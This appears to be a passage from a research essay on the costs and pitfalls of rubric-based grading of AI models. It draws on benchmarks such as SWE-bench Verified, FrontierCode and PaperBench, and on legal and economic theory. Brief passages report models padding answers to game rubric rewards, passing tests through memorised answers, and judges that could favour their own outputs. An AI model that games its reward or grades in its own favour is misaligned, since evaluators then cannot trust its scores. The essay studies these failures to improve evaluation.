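One disagreement followed by a reversal can't establish a motive. Stronger evidence would be a company repeatedly describing borderline results in its own favour, and doing so more often under vague thresholds than under exact ones. Anthropic could make such a pattern easier to detect by setting the measure, the baseline period and a time limit for "expect" before the next results arrive.

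## What does a tighter rubric cost?

Most of the money goes into writing the criteria, since language models can now apply them for a few cents each or less. The loss of accuracy is often a bigger problem than the expense. A detailed rubric can lead graders to fail good work that the rubric's author didn't foresee, and to accept only one answer to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

### Writing the criteria

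Chen and colleagues say researchers began having models write rubrics because the cost of having experts write the criteria was prohibitive. How much work experts must do depends heavily on the task. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 rubrics for grading how well AI documents patient visits. That is about 18 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour.

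Rubrics for longer work take much more time. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, collected criteria for reports by AI research agents, and Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, did the same for reports that a physicist, chemist, banker or consultant might ask a junior colleague to write. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether AI agents could replicate machine learning papers, and worked on each rubric with one of the paper's original authors. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes go into it, to write coding tasks and their grading criteria.

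| Benchmark | Size | Expert labour |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 80 tasks, about 15 to 60 criteria each | 10 to 20 hours per task |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 tasks, 2,593 criteria | about 28 hours per task |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks | more than 40 hours per task |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, 8,316 criteria | several weeks per paper |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because most of them include the time spent writing the task. A lot of the work is revision. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the experts' criteria as needing improvement.

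Models write rubrics for far less. In the clinical study, OpenAI's o3 produced them for about 2 cents each, and the researchers report that using them did not reduce agreement about which systems were best. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the median rubric for a coding task cost $1.16 to generate, or about a quarter of that with the provider's discount for text the model had already processed. But a cheap rubric can be a bad one, like the model-written security checklist that failed nearly every correct report. Experts could edit a model's draft, but Sharma and colleagues decided against this because a draft might anchor the experts' judgment.

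### Applying them

A language model can cheaply apply a rubric that is expensive for people to apply. In PaperBench, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper, while a judge based on o3-mini graded one for about $66. For research reports, which are shorter, *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on individual criteria, or 2.3 cents each.

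Even cheaper judges are often good enough. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. It marked about 5,000 criteria for 6 cents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much. In 27 accuracy comparisons with three low-cost LLM judges, Jev was clearly better in four and clearly worse in four. Three of the four wins were on yes-or-no checklists, and all four losses were on datasets that mostly used graded scales. This suggests that cheap judges do best with simple verdicts, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

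A cheap judge is safer for ranking systems than for measuring how good they are. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked three research systems in the same order, but gave all three higher scores. Nobody checked which judge was right. In ProfBench, a run with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.50, against $41.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.5 points lower on a measure that rewards agreement with experts and penalises bias toward particular models.

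Adding criteria to a rubric costs little at this stage. Grading each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests, but it raised the bill for one of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges by a factor of only 1.82. In the coding study, where the judge read the whole rubric at once, the cost of a judgment depended more on the length of the code than on the number of criteria. Rubrics with 12 or more criteria added less than a fifth of a cent to each judgment.

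Adding a second cheap judge doesn't improve accuracy much, because the judges make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong but very confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

Judging costs grow quickly in training. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* that a run on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers per question and five passes through the data, takes about a million judge calls. Marking 12 criteria separately for each answer would require 12 million verdicts. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid, that would cost about $150 with Jev and $49,000 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and more if the answers were longer.

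Rezaei and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training judge. They gave the rubric to a frozen copy of the model, then trained the original, without the rubric, to match the copy's next-word predictions. In medicine, this raised rubric scores by an average of 6.1 points across four models, compared with 5.9 for training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training with a stronger judge sometimes worked better. The method avoids a training judge's mistakes, but it doesn't address qualities the rubric omits.

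### When detail pays for itself

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) when it is worth paying to settle details in advance. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court works out what it means afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule pays off when the same situation comes up often enough:

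number of cases needed = cost of writing the rule / saving per case

If a PaperBench rubric takes an expert three 40-hour weeks to write at $100 an hour, it costs $12,000. If grading an attempt by hand takes 30 hours at the same rate, an automated judge that costs $66 per attempt saves $2,934 each time, and the total savings exceed the cost of the rubric on the fifth attempt. Starace and colleagues ran 646 attempts on 20 papers, or about 32 per paper. A company that wants to check a single report would do better to ask an expert for their opinion than to write a rubric.

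Critics often complain that rules prohibit harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow replied that this happens because many rules are simple, not because lawmakers settle them in advance. A rule can include every exception that a court would consider, if someone can foresee the exceptions and is willing to draft them. Code benchmarks have shown that such exceptions are hard to foresee.

### Tests that fail correct code

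SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. A program runs the tests, so the grading leaves no room for interpretation. OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems for unfair tests before releasing the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

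In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never requested. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs because the programmer who wrote the original solution fixed them all at once.

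The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, though the unaudited problems may have flaws too. OpenAI chose problems that its own model kept failing, so the audit was much more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers the opposite mistake, in which tests accept bad solutions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviews. Some were badly written, and others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. METR also had maintainers review solutions to 27 problems that the tests had rejected, and they found valid solutions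 for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but maintainers also reject working code for poor style, so they may have rejected some of the same working solutions that over-strict tests did.

Over-specific tests also reward models that have seen the answers. One problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. A model that understood the problem but hadn't memorised the project's history would have had no reason to choose that name, so the tight wording didn't prevent gaming here.

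OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, many because of over-strict tests, and withdraws the recommendation. The underlying problem is that programmers wrote these tests to check their own change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

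### Asking whether a professional would accept the work

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Each project's maintainer divides the criteria into blockers, which code must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points of quality. Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

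Several steps protect against over-strict criteria. A language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so a different function name doesn't cause a failure. The task's author writes a valid but unusual solution, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

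The result is still a tight rubric, because a maintainer's judgment went into it in advance and the grader only has to apply it. In one task, the model has to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

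*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) leaves much more to the grader. The researchers gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. They first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They then asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as a professional's version, which the evaluators could see. Three evaluators judged each piece of work, and the majority decided.

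This standard is easy to write but laborious to apply, which is consistent with Kaplow's argument. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading each new agent on the 230 private projects takes about 131 hours of human labour.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance because they rejected nearly all the work. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could also call it equal, they agreed in 56.9% of cases, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the agents' work becomes more complex.

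Even experts judging their own projects are inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. The sample is small, and standards may have risen since. Still, without this comparison, a model whose code was as good as the accepted human code would have appeared to fail about a third of the time.

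### Why listed criteria miss quality

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding a precise measure can make performance worse. Suppose a programmer has ten hours, and the value of the code is the hours spent making it work multiplied by the hours spent making it easy to maintain. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer pays a bonus only for passing tests, the programmer spends all ten hours making the code work, and its value is 10 × 0 = 0. Under a flat wage, a programmer who doesn't mind either job might well split the time evenly. So an employer can do better by paying no bonus, even for something it measures perfectly, if the bonus would draw effort away from something important that it can't measure.

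The medical models that learned to pad their answers fit this theory, since their rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer included. The nearest equivalent to a weak bonus in training is the penalty for moving too far from the original model. That penalty protected quality only when the model learned almost nothing. The theory applies less when the listed and unlisted qualities improve together, or when a developer uses a rubric only for testing, not training.

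The education researcher Royce Sadler raised a deeper objection in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Teachers often find that an essay does well on every criterion but is still mediocre, or that an excellent essay scores badly. Sadler argued that no fixed list of criteria can prevent this, because some important qualities become apparent only when the teacher reads a particular piece of work. The criteria also overlap and affect one another, so adding up separate marks distorts the overall judgment. Sadler proposed that experienced assessors instead judge the work as a whole and then explain which criteria mattered.

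Mazeika and colleagues ran into the problem Sadler describes, but don't report how often. In the medical training experiments, one overall score protected quality better than separate marks did, which also fits Sadler's description.

A rubric's author can add recurring faults to the list once somebody notices them, and most faults probably do recur. FrontierCode revises its criteria in roughly this way. This doesn't help with a fault or a virtue that appears only once. Sadler's alternative depends on assessors who share a sense of quality, and the maintainers' 68% suggests that even experienced people share it imperfectly.

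### Settling questions that people dispute

Some disagreement between graders is worth keeping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies one of a word's several legitimate meanings without the debate people would normally have over it. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT which books did. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages arguably qualify, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that the answer depends on interpretation.

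Tightening a rubric's wording until judges agree may hide legitimate disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which several models applied the principles that Anthropic had written for training its models. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran the study treated this disagreement as a defect and proposed refining the principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that people disagree about humanity's benefit for good reasons, and that agreement between the models might be worse because it would look like a consensus that doesn't exist.

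This objection matters more for some rubrics than for others. Specifying whether "travel cost" means the bus fare doesn't close off a valuable debate. But defining "legitimate viewpoints" in a rubric for political bias favours one side of a live argument, and that choice will affect the answers users get from every model trained on it. Getting judges to agree more with each other is a poor reason to tighten such a rubric, and it may not make them agree more with people.

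### Letting the judge decline

A judge could instead report that a case has no clear answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy, who may then clarify it.

The main drawback of a tighter rubric is the human time it takes. In the chatbot comparisons that Pan and colleagues analysed, the criteria left 22% without a winner unless somebody set the weights. At that rate, people would have to judge 220 comparisons in a benchmark of 1,000. If three people each spent five minutes on every one, they would need 55 hours in total.

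Dropping those cases takes less work but can distort the ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of the 780 clear comparisons, while people would prefer B in 80% of the other 220. Overall, A wins 468 + 44 = 512 of the 1,000 comparisons, which is almost a tie. Without the unclear cases, A appears to win comfortably. A judge that is allowed to decline also has a new way to favour itself, because it can decline whenever its own answer is about to lose.

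Referring doubtful cases to a better model saves money but adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a cheap model passed its least certain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with the best possible cutoff for referral, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same cases.

### Who makes the choices

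Supporters of tight rubrics can point out that someone also makes these choices under a loose standard, usually without leaving a record. The evaluators have to imagine the "reasonable client", and a failing grade doesn't show which fault was decisive. LLM judges often don't state the trade-off rule they used, and in the hiring experiments each biased decision came with a respectable reason. When the weights are written down, an outsider can at least see them and object.

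Tightening a rubric moves discretion from the grader to the rubric's author rather than removing it, and the author may not know that they are exercising it. For example, a programmer who named a function `get_annotation` was only fixing a bug, but years later whether AI models passed or failed depended on that name.

A rubric author with a stake in the result is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first by a wide margin, scoring more than 48.5 out of 50 in every category. Its reports may have been the best, but a rubric modelled on the kind of report it writes would produce the same result. Judges could all apply such a rubric accurately and agree with each other, and a test for self-preference in the grading would not detect the bias. A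 developer can reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in the result write the criteria before seeing any answers.
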